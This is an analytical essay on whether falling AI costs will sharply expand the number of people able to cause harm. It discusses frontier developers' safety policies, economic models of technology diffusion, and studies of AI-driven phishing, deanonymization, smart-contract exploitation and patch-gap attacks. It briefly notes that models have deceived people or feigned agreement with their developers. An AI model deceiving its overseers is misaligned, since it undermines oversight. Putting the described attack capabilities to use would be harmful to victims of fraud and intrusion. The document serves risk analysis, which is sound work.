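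Anthropic's other reasons were that governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that some of the safeguards it expected to need were beyond any single company. It cited the think tank RAND, which considers the highest level in its scheme for protecting model weights "currently not possible". Version 3 therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Williams and Freund say the company used to start from strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals did not match them, but now starts from weaker ones that it will raise if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

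Version 3 also makes risk creep easier to see. If Anthropic judges industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain how this affected its decision. It has also promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if their marginal contribution is small. Readers could then see both the 1.5 and the 26, but the policy doesn't specify how large the second number may become before Anthropic must stop.

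### Whether a second unguarded model adds risk

All competitor clauses depend on the idea that a company adds little risk by lowering its safeguards to match a similar model that already has weak ones. Williams and colleagues find that, for misuse, this is true only if criminals know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold, because models with different strengths can do more harm in combination.

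Price affects whether a criminal gains by switching models. Suppose a rival's unguarded model can carry out the invoice fraud for $500 an attempt, and a second company's model is just as capable but costs $50. If the second company compares only abilities and safeguards, it will conclude that removing its own protections adds no risk, even though doing so would make the fraud ten times cheaper. OpenAI's condition about overall risk would rule out removing them, provided that its evaluators took price into account.

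The argument for matching a rival is weaker still for accidents. If a model sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second such model reaches and harms more people. The blog post *Marginal Risk is BS* compares AI developers to virus laboratories. If a careless laboratory has a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic, it is not excused because another laboratory is equally careless. The comparison works well for accidents, since the two laboratories together would have almost a 2 percent chance each month. It works less well for misuse, because a criminal who already has one unguarded model may gain little from an identical one.

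A marginal risk can also be small because the total risk is very large. In a case like one raised in the comments on the post, three developers each have an independent 80 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, so the chance that at least one does so is 99.2 percent. If one developer withdrew, that chance would fall only to 96 percent, so each could truthfully say that stopping would reduce the risk by about three percentage points.

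A company must also establish that its rival's model is as capable and as poorly protected as the company believes. It may know little about the rival's safeguards, and it has a commercial reason to think they are weak. Developers cannot always tell whether their own models have crossed a threshold, and they have even less evidence about other companies' models.

### The grey zone

Uncertainty of this kind was behind much of the reasoning for version 3. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's work on the new policy, describes a "grey zone" where a developer can show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high. Anthropic had by then been in this zone for nine months over the risk from biological weapons. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that companies would cross early enough to prevent serious danger but late enough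 to persuade governments to act.

If a single line is drawn at the lower edge of this zone, the developer must act as soon as it cannot show that its model is safe. That is practical when the response is a filter on dangerous questions, which is roughly what Anthropic added for biology. If the response is a pause that might last years, rivals will probably continue and the public may see no reason for alarm. Karnofsky fears that such a pause would look like crying wolf. If the line is drawn at the upper edge, the evidence for acting will persuade more people, but by then the dangerous model may have been in use for a long time.

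One answer is to use both edges of the grey zone, with cheaper safeguards at the lower edge and the most expensive ones at the upper. A fixed baseline would not remove this zone, because a developer can know exactly what it is comparing its model with and still get an unclear result.

The zone seems to be wider for some harms than for others. OpenAI was unsure for only weeks whether Astra had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity, probably because a company can test hacking on computers but needs slow laboratory trials for biology. Karnofsky had doubted that such a policy would make any leading company slow down significantly on its own, and OpenAI's two-week pause in training is a weak counterexample.

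### Retroactive commitments

People's standards can shift with the baseline. After seven models have each made fraud slightly easier, an eighth may seem unremarkable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a slippery slope toward accepting increasingly dangerous models. One proposed remedy is the retroactive if-then commitment, in which developers act as if they had written their commitments several years ago and adopt the safeguards they would have promised then.

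For example, a commitment written in 2020 might have required a pause once an AI system appeared to deceive people or to feign agreement with its developers' aims. Models have since done this or come close, so under the proposal companies should pause until safety researchers agree on what to do. An ambiguous result would be enough to trigger the commitment, so the threshold is at the lower edge of the grey zone. In the fraud example, the eighth company would have to ask what it would have promised, before any of the models existed, about a model that cut 120 hours of work to five.

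Nobody wrote these commitments, and people will disagree about what they would have contained. Some old fears were also mistaken, or at least the people who held them came to think so. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards for models with some ability to copy themselves and operate independently. In October 2024, Anthropic decided that this level of ability did not call for those safeguards and replaced the requirement with further testing. The change may have been a sensible correction or an example of drift, and asking what people thought in 2023 cannot tell us which.

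Developers could avoid the guesswork by testing new models against thresholds they have already published and explaining any change in their response. For example, Google could report whether its current models meet the cost-based cyber thresholds it dropped in September 2025.

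## How a steady fall in cost becomes a sudden rise in capable actors

When the work behind an invoice fraud shrinks from 120 hours to five, the number of people who commit it may hardly change or may grow a hundredfold, depending on how many people the extra work had deterred. The second premise of the cost collapse argument is that a steady fall in barriers can greatly enlarge the actor pool. Since the 1950s, economists have studied a harmless version of this question, often among farmers, by asking why people adopt the same useful technique at such different times.

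### Why some people adopt later than others

In 1957, the economist Zvi Griliches published a study of hybrid corn, a more productive seed that spread across the United States from the 1930s. In each state, the hybrids' share of corn acreage followed an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it neared its ceiling. Griliches linked the speed of the rise to how profitable the seed was for farmers. He linked the starting date to seed companies' expected profits, because the companies had to breed varieties for each region and began with the most promising markets. But Paul David (2003) points out in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth* that Griliches did not explain why farmers within a single state did not all switch at once.

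Contagion is one explanation for the S-curve. Edwin Mansfield proposed in 1961 that people adopt an innovation after hearing about it from someone who already uses it. If P is the share of people who have adopted, the chance that a random meeting pairs a user with a non-user is proportional to P × (1 − P). This product is small when hardly anyone has adopted, largest when half have, and small again near the end, so adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then slows. Frank Bass applied a similar idea to household goods in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). In his model, some people make their first purchase on their own initiative, while others become more likely to buy as the number of previous buyers grows. Bass tested the model on data for eleven products, and it predicted the peak in sales well.

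David had offered a different explanation in 1966, when he studied the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine for harvesting grain. A reaper cost the same whatever the size of the farm, but it saved more labour on a large one, so only farmers with enough grain could recover the price. News of the machine was therefore not sufficient to make smaller farmers buy it. They bought only after the design had improved and the machine had become cheaper relative to hired labour. If z* is the smallest acreage of grain at which a reaper pays for itself, the share of farmers who buy one is

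D(z*) = 1 − F(z*),

where F(z*) is the share of farmers with less grain than that. As z* falls, D rises. David calls this a "moving equilibrium", because at every moment each farmer, with or without a reaper, has made the right choice at current prices.

Economists call this a threshold model, where the threshold is each adopter's own limit, not an AI capability threshold. Stephen Davies developed a version in 1979 in which firm sizes follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. These models are also called probit models, after a statistical function based on the bell curve.

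Contagion and threshold models can both produce an S-curve, so we can't tell from the curve's shape which explanation is right. *Models of Technology Diffusion*, a survey of the field, distinguishes them by what limits adoption, which is lack of information in contagion models and differences in adopters' goals and abilities in threshold (probit) models. If the cost stops falling, adoption continues in a contagion model as the news spreads, but stops in a simple threshold model. The cost collapse argument relies on the threshold model, because most would-be fraudsters presumably already know that fake invoices can work.

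The threshold model also worked well for at least one other set of farms. In *The Mechanization of Reaping in Nineteenth-Century Ontario*, Richard Pomfret added the distribution of farm sizes to David's model and reproduced the S-curve of the reaper's adoption between 1850 and 1870. Improvements to the machine explained more of its spread than larger farms or changes in wages and prices did. The cost of a harmful act could likewise fall because AI models improve, as well as because they get cheaper.

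### From three capable actors to 50,000

To apply the model to crime, replace the farmer's acreage with the would-be offender's budget. Each person can spend up to some limit and becomes able to pay once the cost falls below it. If budgets follow a lognormal distribution, then

capable actors = N × [1 − Φ((log c − μ)/σ)].

N is the number of people who want to cause the harm, and c is the cost of causing it. μ is the logarithm of the median budget, and σ measures how widely budgets spread around the median on a logarithmic scale. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. The expression in square brackets is the share of those N people whose budget exceeds c.

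Suppose 100,000 people would like to carry out a certain attack and their median budget is $1,000, so μ is 3 in base-10 logarithms. Let σ be 1, which means about two-thirds of these people can spend between $100 and $10,000. The attack costs $10 million at first, and the cost falls tenfold every year. After two years it is $100,000, which has a logarithm of 5, two standard deviations above the median. Φ(2) is 0.97725, so 2.275 percent of the 100,000, or 2,275 people, can afford the attack. The table gives the results for each year, and for two alternatives in which budgets are closer together or further apart.

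| Years passed | Cost | Able to pay (σ = 1) | Budgets closer together (σ = 0.5) | Budgets further apart (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | 3 | 0 | 2,275 |
| 1 | $1 million | 135 | 0 | 6,681 |
| 2 | $100,000 | 2,275 | 3 | 15,866 |
| 3 | $10,000 | 15,866 | 2,275 | 30,854 |
| 4 | $1,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |

The cost falls at the same rate every year, but with σ at 1 the number of people who can pay it rises by about 130 in the first year and by more than 34,000 in the fourth. The fifth year would add as many as the fourth, after which growth would slow because most of the 100,000 could already pay. Proportional growth is fastest at the start, when the number rises more than fortyfold, but it would be easy to miss because so few people are involved.

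If a model had already crossed a capability threshold when three people could afford the attack, that threshold would not register the increase to 50,000 people.

The speed of the rise depends on how widely budgets vary. If they are close together, the number of people able to pay goes from 3 to 50,000 in two years, but if they are far apart, thousands can pay from the beginning and the increase is gradual. There are no good data on the budgets of would-be offenders, and the bell curve is an assumption. Among the rich, the number of people tends to fall more slowly as wealth increases than a lognormal distribution implies. If the number able to pay rose tenfold whenever the cost fell tenfold, the sequence would be 5, 50, 500, 5,000 and 50,000. Total growth would be similar, but the early years would look less dramatic.

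David shows why counting offenders would not settle the matter. With a distribution slightly different from the lognormal, and a cost that falls at a constant rate λ, the share D of people who have adopted by time t satisfies

ln(D/(1 − D)) = γλt + constant,

where γ is larger the more closely people's limits bunch together. The steepness of the S-curve depends only on the product γλ. A rapid rise in offenders could therefore mean that the cost is falling quickly, or that it is falling slowly through a range where many people have similar budgets. Someone would have to measure the cost separately to find out which.

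The rise can be more abrupt when people expect costs to keep falling. In later work with Trond Olsen, David considered buyers who expect a machine to get cheaper. Such a buyer does best to buy when the profit lost by waiting a little longer equals the interest saved plus the expected fall in price. In the example above, a group planning a single attack could save 90 percent by waiting a year. If many groups waited, there would be fewer early attacks and more later ones. A fraudster who pays separately for each attempt has less reason to wait.

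### When an attempt pays

Criminals who want money care less about whether they can afford an attempt than about whether they will profit from it. An attempt pays on average when

p × G > c,

where p is the chance of success, G is the gain from a success and c is the cost of the attempt. Suppose a small company would lose $4,000 to a fake invoice, and one attempt in a thousand succeeds. The company is worth $4 per attempt to a fraudster. If each attempt costs $10, the fraudster loses $6 on average and has no reason to try. At 10 cents an attempt, the average profit is $3.90.

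The company had been safe only because it was not worth attacking, and it loses that protection when the cost falls below $4, even though it is no more gullible than before and the fake invoices may be no better. Targets differ in value much as offenders differ in budget, so a steady fall in cost can expose many targets within a short time. This increase in targets multiplies with the increase in offenders. If ten times as many people can attack and each finds ten times as many worthwhile targets, there are a hundred times as many possible pairings of attacker and victim.

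A lower cost also lets the same budget buy more attempts. With $1,000, a fraudster can make 100 attempts at $10 each, with about a 10 percent chance of at least one success. At 10 cents each, the same money buys 10,000 attempts, and the fraudster can expect ten successes worth $40,000 in total. The proceeds can pay for more attempts, so a small starting budget soon stops being a limit. For profitable crimes, the formula for capable actors may therefore understate the growth in their number. It fits terrorism better because an attack usually earns nothing.

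Security often depends on this kind of calculation. In *Levels of Friction*, Zvi Mowshowitz observes that fully defending against a determined fraudster is far too expensive, so it is better to impose enough friction that fraudsters don't bother. He also gives a legal example that is already under way. Applying for a software job used to take enough effort to limit the number of applicants, but AI has made it so easy that, in his account, applying through a public portal no longer works. This is an observation rather than a measurement, and employers have responded by adding friction elsewhere. Still, it illustrates how a filter can fail when each attempt takes little effort, even if the quality of the attempts stays the same.

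The cost in the profit condition has to include the risk of punishment. If each attempt carries a one in 100,000 chance of arrest, and the fraudster would pay $1 million to avoid prison, that risk adds $10 to the cost of each attempt. The company worth $4 would then be unprofitable to attack even if the AI were free. Cheaper AI exposes such targets only if the risk of arrest is already very low or AI reduces it, for instance by letting criminals work from countries where the police will not pursue them.

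### Money and organization as separate limits

Some innovations are cheap but still spread slowly. The political scientist Michael Horowitz explains this with adoption-capacity theory, which he applied to states in *The Diffusion of Military Power*. To adopt a new way of fighting, an army or armed group needs the money to buy or build the technology and the ability to change how it recruits, trains and operates.

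Suicide bombing is an unusually clear case of a tactic limited by organization rather than money. Horowitz, in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010), cites an estimate of $150 for the hardware. Organizing the attacks is much harder, because a group must find people willing to kill themselves, train them differently and accept losing them. Horowitz studied 233 terrorist groups that had carried out more than one attack and killed at least one person. Among religious groups, the estimated probability of adopting the tactic was between 50 and 60 percent for those up to five years old, falling to 27 percent by year 15 and 15 percent by year 22. For non-religious groups, it never exceeded 7.5 percent.

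Horowitz attributes the effect of age to settled routines and leaders whose status depends on older methods. The Palestine Liberation Organization, the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA were all well established when the modern tactic appeared in the early 1980s, and none adopted it in the short or medium term. Contact between groups also mattered, as in the contagion models. Al-Qaeda had money, weapons and committed members, but still sent people to learn from Hezbollah before it bombed US embassies in East Africa in 1998.

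Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli dispute these conclusions, arguing in *The spread of military innovations* that groups turn to suicide attacks when they face states with much stronger conventional forces. Their reply to Horowitz, *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (Gilli and Gilli, 2015), describes the problems with his data. Horowitz measured each group's age from its founding to 2006, even if the group had dissolved long before, so a group that existed only in 1983 counts as 23 years old. Of the 41 groups that adopted the tactic, 18 were founded after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and may have formed with the intention of using it.

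Gilli and Gilli's most important objection is that Horowitz treats every group that did not adopt suicide bombing as unable to, although some may not have wanted to. When they add a measure of incentive, based on the opposing army's armoured vehicles per soldier, the effect of a group's age is no longer statistically significant in seven of nine versions of the analysis. Horowitz answers that suicide bombers mostly attack fixed targets such as police stations, so armoured vehicles are a poor measure of incentive. Neither side has direct evidence of what the groups wanted.

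At $150, almost any of these groups could have afforded the tactic, but 192 of the 233 did not adopt it. Whether they lacked the organization or the will, cutting the price to $15 would have changed little. In the formula, the number able to pay would be close to N, but the number able to act could be far smaller if another barrier stopped them.

AI might also lower the organizational limit. In the invoice example, one person with an AI system does the work of a team without having to recruit or manage anyone. Replacing people is harder for a terrorist group, because software cannot supply a member's willingness to die.

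### Cronin on open technologies

The strongest historical case for the critics comes from *Power to the People*, by the international security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin. The book distinguishes closed technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from open ones that the public can buy, use and adapt. Open technologies surprise governments because people find violent uses for them that their inventors never intended. In a review of the book, *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*, Hammes (2020) lists low cost among the characteristics that violent groups look for in a weapon, along with being easy to obtain, use, carry and hide.

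Dynamite had most of these characteristics. Alfred Nobel developed it for industry and tried to control it through patents, but imitators produced as many as 125 varieties, according to *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), a set of reviews with a reply from Cronin. Cronin collected reports of 1,291 bombings, and Hammes, one of the reviewers, writes that the vast majority took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. *Book Review − Power to the People* (Stiles, 2023) gives the distance as 200 miles for most dynamite attacks in Europe.

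Bombers evidently used what they could get nearby, which fits the idea that access limited them. But the factories served mines, railways and cities, and the anarchists and their targets were often in the same industrial regions, so the bombings might have clustered there even if dynamite had been equally available everywhere. The distances also give no information about price.

Cronin's other main case is the AK-47 rifle, which began as a closed technology. The Soviet Union kept it secret at first, then supplied it to allies, and factories from Egypt to China were soon making it. Rebels won 34.9 percent of their wars against states between 1900 and 1949, and 55 percent after 1950. Law and colleagues report Cronin's caution that the rifle was not the only reason for this increase. Colonial empires were collapsing in the same period, and both superpowers were arming rebels, so the figures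 cannot isolate the effect of a cheap rifle.

Cronin chose dynamite and the AK-47 because they had an outsized effect on political violence. She also examined explosives that never caught on in the same way, such as guncotton, which helps show what made dynamite different. But because she chose her two main cases for their effect, her study cannot show how often a cheap and dangerous technology leads to widespread violence.

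Stiles's findings are more useful on timing. Violent groups usually rely on what she calls second- or third-wave technology rather than the newest. The critics' argument also depends on this delay. A developer tests a model when it is new and expensive, but the people most likely to misuse its abilities may not get them until years later, from cheaper models.

### What the formula leaves out

An actor's own budget may not limit their access to a tool if they can share or rent it. David's account of the reaper assumed that each farmer had to buy a machine for that farm alone, but Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode (1995) found that a surprisingly large number of small farmers were among the early buyers. Farmers shared reapers and hired them out to one another, so a small farm did not need enough grain to justify a whole machine. Criminals can also rent tools, share accounts or work for a percentage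 of the proceeds. Where they do, the actor pool grows earlier than the formula implies. A later fall in the purchase price may add fewer people than expected because many already have access.

The formula also takes N, the number of people who want to cause the harm, as given. N may be very large for fraud but tiny for an attack meant to kill thousands, and lower costs cannot make more than N people capable. If only 100 people in the world wanted to carry out the attack in the table, the expected number able to pay for it would still rise from almost none to about 16 after three years and 50 after four. Fifty people able to carry out a mass-casualty attack would be a serious danger, while 50 more fraudsters would hardly matter, so a small N weakens the argument most for minor crimes.

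N could grow as costs fall, if people who had never seriously considered a crime try it because it has become easy. The evidence is less clear for violent causes. Jennifer Spindel, one of the reviewers in the roundtable by Law and colleagues, points to an Islamic State recruiter who reportedly spent up to seven hours a day on Skype with a young woman. The calls cost almost nothing, but persuading her took much labour. Spindel takes this as evidence against a sharp rise in recruits from digital technology alone. An AI system that could hold such conversations would remove much of that labour, though it might not be as persuasive.

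Some harms also saturate, meaning that each further attempt does less damage than the last. Spindel observes that social media gives anyone a global audience but also greatly increases the competition for its attention. Propaganda that costs a tenth as much to produce will not necessarily persuade ten times as many people. Fraud can saturate too. If the small company receives so many fake invoices that its staff begin to check every one by phone, the chance of success might fall from one in a thousand to one in 100,000. An attempt would then be worth only 4 cents, so the company would be safe again even if each attempt cost 10 cents. But the checks would take staff time, and the first victims would already have lost their money.

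## Money and time: what an attempt costs now

The third premise of the cost collapse argument is that the barriers of cost, time and skill are falling. There is strong evidence that AI is getting cheaper. There is less evidence about crimes, because few researchers have estimated what a harmful act costs, and even fewer have done so for the same act more than once.

### From the price of a token to the price of a crime

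AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text slightly shorter than an average word. A fall in the token price does not always make a crime cheaper. Suppose a model costs $2 per million tokens, a fake invoice takes 500,000 tokens to prepare and send, and one attempt in a thousand succeeds. Each success also requires $1,500 of other spending, mostly on a bank account that the police cannot trace. The table shows how a tenfold fall in the token price would affect the cost of each success.

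| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $2 | $0.20 |
| Cost of reaching a fixed test score (per question, at 20,000 tokens) | 4 cents | 0.4 cents |
| AI cost per successful attempt | $1,000 | $100 |
| Cost of the whole operation, per success | $2,500 | $1,600 |

The first three figures fall by 90 percent, but the whole operation becomes only 36 percent cheaper. Even if the AI were free, each success would still cost $1,500.

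The AI cost per success does not always fall in line with the token price, either. A newer model might use ten times as many tokens per question, which would cancel out the lower token price. If it also wrote better invoices and succeeded once in a hundred attempts, the AI cost per success would fall tenfold without any change in price.

### How fast a fixed level of performance gets cheaper

The best-known estimate concerns the cost of reaching a fixed test score. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, describe how the research group Epoch AI tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on each of five benchmarks over about three years. The benchmarks covered mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell by 47 percent a quarter on average, or about 13-fold a year. It fell 7- to 10-fold a year for game-based puzzles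 and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics.

The main example is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In early 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75 percent on it for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for four hundredths of a cent a question, a 725-fold fall. At the average rate, the cost would have fallen only about 47-fold in that time.

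Part of the difference is that prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new. Roodman and Bye estimate that they initially fall by 66 percent a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, the rate is 32 percent a quarter, or less than fivefold a year. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. At the initial rate, an attack that used $1,000 worth of a leading model's time would need about $13 worth a year later, if attacks followed the same trend as exams.

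*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) gives a somewhat lower estimate. It combines archived token prices from April 2024 onwards with records of how many tokens each model used on a benchmark. Among models offering the best performance for their price, the cost of a given score on science and mathematics tests fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. For software engineering, which is closer to hacking, the paper had only 21 data points, and its estimate was too uncertain to rule out no fall at all.

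Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate technical progress from price competition. They looked only at open-weight models, which probably sell at close to the cost of running them because any company can host them. After allowing for cheaper hardware, they estimated that better methods cut prices about threefold each year. This part of the fall is hard to reverse. Nils Lehr, a reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, wrote that AI companies are selling at a loss, so investors may be paying for some of the decline. If that money ran out, companies could raise their prices, but criminals could still use the open models they had already downloaded.

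A broader measure shows a much smaller fall. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, analysed 21,024 posted prices, adjusted for each model's capability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from about 10 to 59 percent. Individual models hardly got cheaper, and nearly all of the fall came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices. A regulator who tracked only the prices of existing models would have missed most of it.

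Zhu's index covers the whole market, while Epoch tracks the cheapest model that reaches a given score. Epoch's method is closer to a criminal's choice, since a criminal has no reason to pay the average price when a cheaper model works. But even the cheapest models in Zhu's data fell in price more slowly than Epoch estimated. Zhu also could not establish that the price per completed task had fallen. That result does not refute Epoch's estimate, because Zhu had only one count of each model's token use, from mid-2026, and data on only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch identified as cheapest for their performance.

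Zhu also warns that newer models may have been trained on the benchmark questions, a problem that applies to all these estimates. He found signs of this in six of the nine older benchmarks he could check. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of models, but it made the estimated fall in price much slower under two of his three statistical methods. If a small, cheap model does well partly because it has memorized the answers, the cost of achieving a given test score will have fallen further than the cost of doing real work.

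Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that real work also involves retries, checks and a person who approves the result, and therefore expected the cost of finished work to fall more slowly. This applies less to some crimes than to honest business, because a fraudster who sends a thousand fake invoices can ignore fifty garbled ones, while a company would have to correct them and apologize to its customers.

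### Why the newest abilities stay expensive

Last year's AI abilities get cheaper, but the newest ones can cost as much as before, or more. Gundlach and colleagues found that the typical cost of running a benchmark had stayed flat or risen because the best models were larger and produced much longer chains of reasoning. Testing some models on software engineering cost thousands of dollars.

Suppose a model can do a certain task for $1, and a year later the same task costs 10 cents because tokens are cheaper. If the developer's newest model uses 100 times as many tokens to solve a harder task, that task costs $10 at the new price. An observer who follows only the leading models would see costs rise from $1 to $10, even though the cost of the original task fell by 90 percent.

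An evaluator who tests a model only when it is new might reasonably conclude that few criminals would pay $1,000 for an attempt, but that conclusion could be wrong within a year.

The adaptation window is the time between when an ability first appears in a leading model and when it becomes cheap and widely available. Its length depends on what counts as widely available. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its general capability index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a longer gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. The leading open model in that comparison was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

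The largest open models need expensive servers, but smaller ones can run on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500. Using data up to August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that these smaller models lag 6 to 12 months behind the best models. The lag in practical ability may be somewhat longer, because small models are more often tuned to do well on particular benchmarks. Once a model runs on a criminal's own computer, each further attempt costs little more than electricity, and no company can monitor the requests or close the account.

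The earlier calculation in which the number of capable attackers rose from 3 to 50,000 assumed that an attack became ten times cheaper each year. Epoch's figures make that rate plausible for the AI part of an attack. It may or may not be plausible for the other parts, depending on the kind of attack.

### What a harmful act costs

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested emails designed to trick particular people into clicking a link, using 101 participants in four groups. Of those sent generic phishing emails, 12 percent clicked, compared with 54 percent of those sent emails by human experts. The rate was also 54 percent for an AI tool that researched each target and wrote the email without help, and 56 percent when a person could correct the tool's work.

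With only about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a gap of 20 percentage points between the experts and the AI. The difference from generic emails is too large to dismiss because of the small sample. Heiding and colleagues calculated that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when the attacker has many targets. That figure comes from an economic model, since the experiment measured clicks and nobody lost money.

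Attackers used to have to choose between cheap, generic mass phishing and persuasive personal emails that took an expert's time. The experiment suggests that they no longer have to make that choice, so personal emails could become profitable against many more people.

Language models can also work out who is behind an anonymous account. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose real identities they knew. They removed direct identifiers such as names and links, then gave the rest of the information to an AI agent with internet access. The agent correctly identified 67 percent of the users, and about 90 percent of the names it offered were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so each correct identification cost roughly $1.50 to $6.

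The same work would take a human investigator hours. At $50 an hour, three hours would cost $150. A government might pay that to identify a dissident, but few people would pay it to identify someone who had annoyed them online. Many anonymous accounts have been safe mainly because nobody thought identifying their owners was worth the trouble. However, the users in the experiment had chosen to link their accounts to their real identities, and may have been less careful than people with something to hide. The success rate for a cautious whistleblower could be much lower.

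The most complete accounts of what an attempt costs come from cryptocurrency, because the value of a flaw there can be measured in money. A smart contract is a program that holds and transfers cryptocurrency automatically, so an attacker who finds a flaw may be able to take the money directly. *AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits* (Xiao, Killian and colleagues, 2025), published by Anthropic, tested models on simulated copies of blockchains, so nobody lost money.

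Xiao and colleagues ran AI agents on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. The agents found two new flaws, together worth $3,694 in simulated proceeds. Running OpenAI's GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract and $1,738 per flaw found. Proceeds averaged $1.30 per contract, leaving a profit of 8 cents.

A profit this small is very sensitive to cost. Xiao and colleagues also compared four generations of Anthropic's Claude models, released within about six months, and found that the number of tokens needed for a successful attack fell by about 70 percent. An attacker could get about 3.4 times as many successes for the same spending. If the cost of examining each contract fell from $1.22 to 36 cents and nothing else changed, including the models' ability to find flaws, the profit would rise about twelvefold, from 8 cents to 94 cents.

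This comparison is one of the few that follow the cost of the same harmful act over time, and it supports the premise that costs are falling. The other studies each give a price at one date, which shows that some acts are now cheap, but we have to infer the fall from what a person's time would have cost before. None of them gives the cost of a whole operation. A phisher must still turn a click into money, and a thief must still launder the cryptocurrency and avoid arrest.

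### Speed and the race to patch

Time is a barrier in two ways. An attack takes hours of work, which the cost of labour captures. It also has to happen before the opportunity disappears, and lower labour costs don't make up for missing that deadline.

When a software company publishes a fix, attackers can study it to learn what was wrong, then target people who have not yet installed it. If half the remaining users update every seven days, an attacker who takes 14 days to build a working attack will find 25 percent of users still vulnerable. One who takes a day will find 91 percent, more than three and a half times as many, and could pay twice as much for the work while still spending less per vulnerable user.

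The security firm Mandiant, in *How Low Can You Go?* (2024), calculated the average time between the release of a fix for a flaw and the first attack that exploited it, excluding flaws exploited before a fix existed. The average fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 32 days in 2021 and 2022, and to five days in 2023. Most of that fall came before language models could do much hacking, so a further fall would not by itself be evidence that AI was the cause.

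Defenders sometimes have no time to respond to a flaw before attackers exploit it. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, reported in *State of Exploitation 2026* that attackers had exploited about 29 percent of the flaws in its 2025 list on or before the day of public disclosure, up from about 24 percent in 2024. The list includes only flaws known to have been exploited, and most flaws never are. For that 29 percent, AI would help attackers by finding flaws sooner, not by reading published fixes faster, because the attackers already knew about the flaw.

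In a test by Epoch AI, researchers gave GLM 5.3 access to fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached its users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Working without human help in an isolated test environment, the model built web pages that could read files from a visitor's computer. It succeeded against six recent versions of Firefox, at a cost of about $1,000 per version.

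Attackers had long been able to exploit this gap, but Bogaart and colleagues observe that doing so used to take considerable time and expertise, or special access to a leading model. Firefox has more than 200 million users, so even $1,000 is a small sum if the attacker can lure many of them to the page. The same approach failed on Chrome, although Epoch thinks it might work with better prompts or a stronger model. The experiment did not cover the work of attracting victims and profiting from their files.

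On October 21, 2026, PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws in the programming language, which is behind an estimated 70 percent of websites. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before website owners could update. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, among others, temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

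By October 26, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation. The break-ins show that some attackers had a working method within five days. Website owners may have patched quickly enough to prevent widespread attacks, or the attackers may have lacked a reason or the means to use the method widely. Defenders still had to restrict major websites to buy time, which is disruptive even when no attack follows.

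Measurements of how capable AI agents are do not measure how fast an attack would be. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR reported that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

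The 27 hours are a person's working time, not the model's. Two models that each complete a 27-hour task in half of their attempts have the same time horizon, even if one needs 40 minutes and the other needs two days. In the patching example, almost every user would still be vulnerable when the first model finished, and about 82 percent would be when the second did.

A 50 percent success rate is also more useful in some attacks than in others. A criminal who can check privately whether an attack works can keep trying, and five independent attempts would give a 97 percent chance of at least one success. But if the first failure alerts the victim, the criminal may not get a second attempt. METR's tasks also do not include a security team that watches for intruders and changes the system in response. Longer time horizons are good evidence that AI can do more of the work in an attack, but the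 hours of work saved and the calendar time needed to prepare an attack have to be measured separately.

### Cheaper defence and the cost of getting around safeguards

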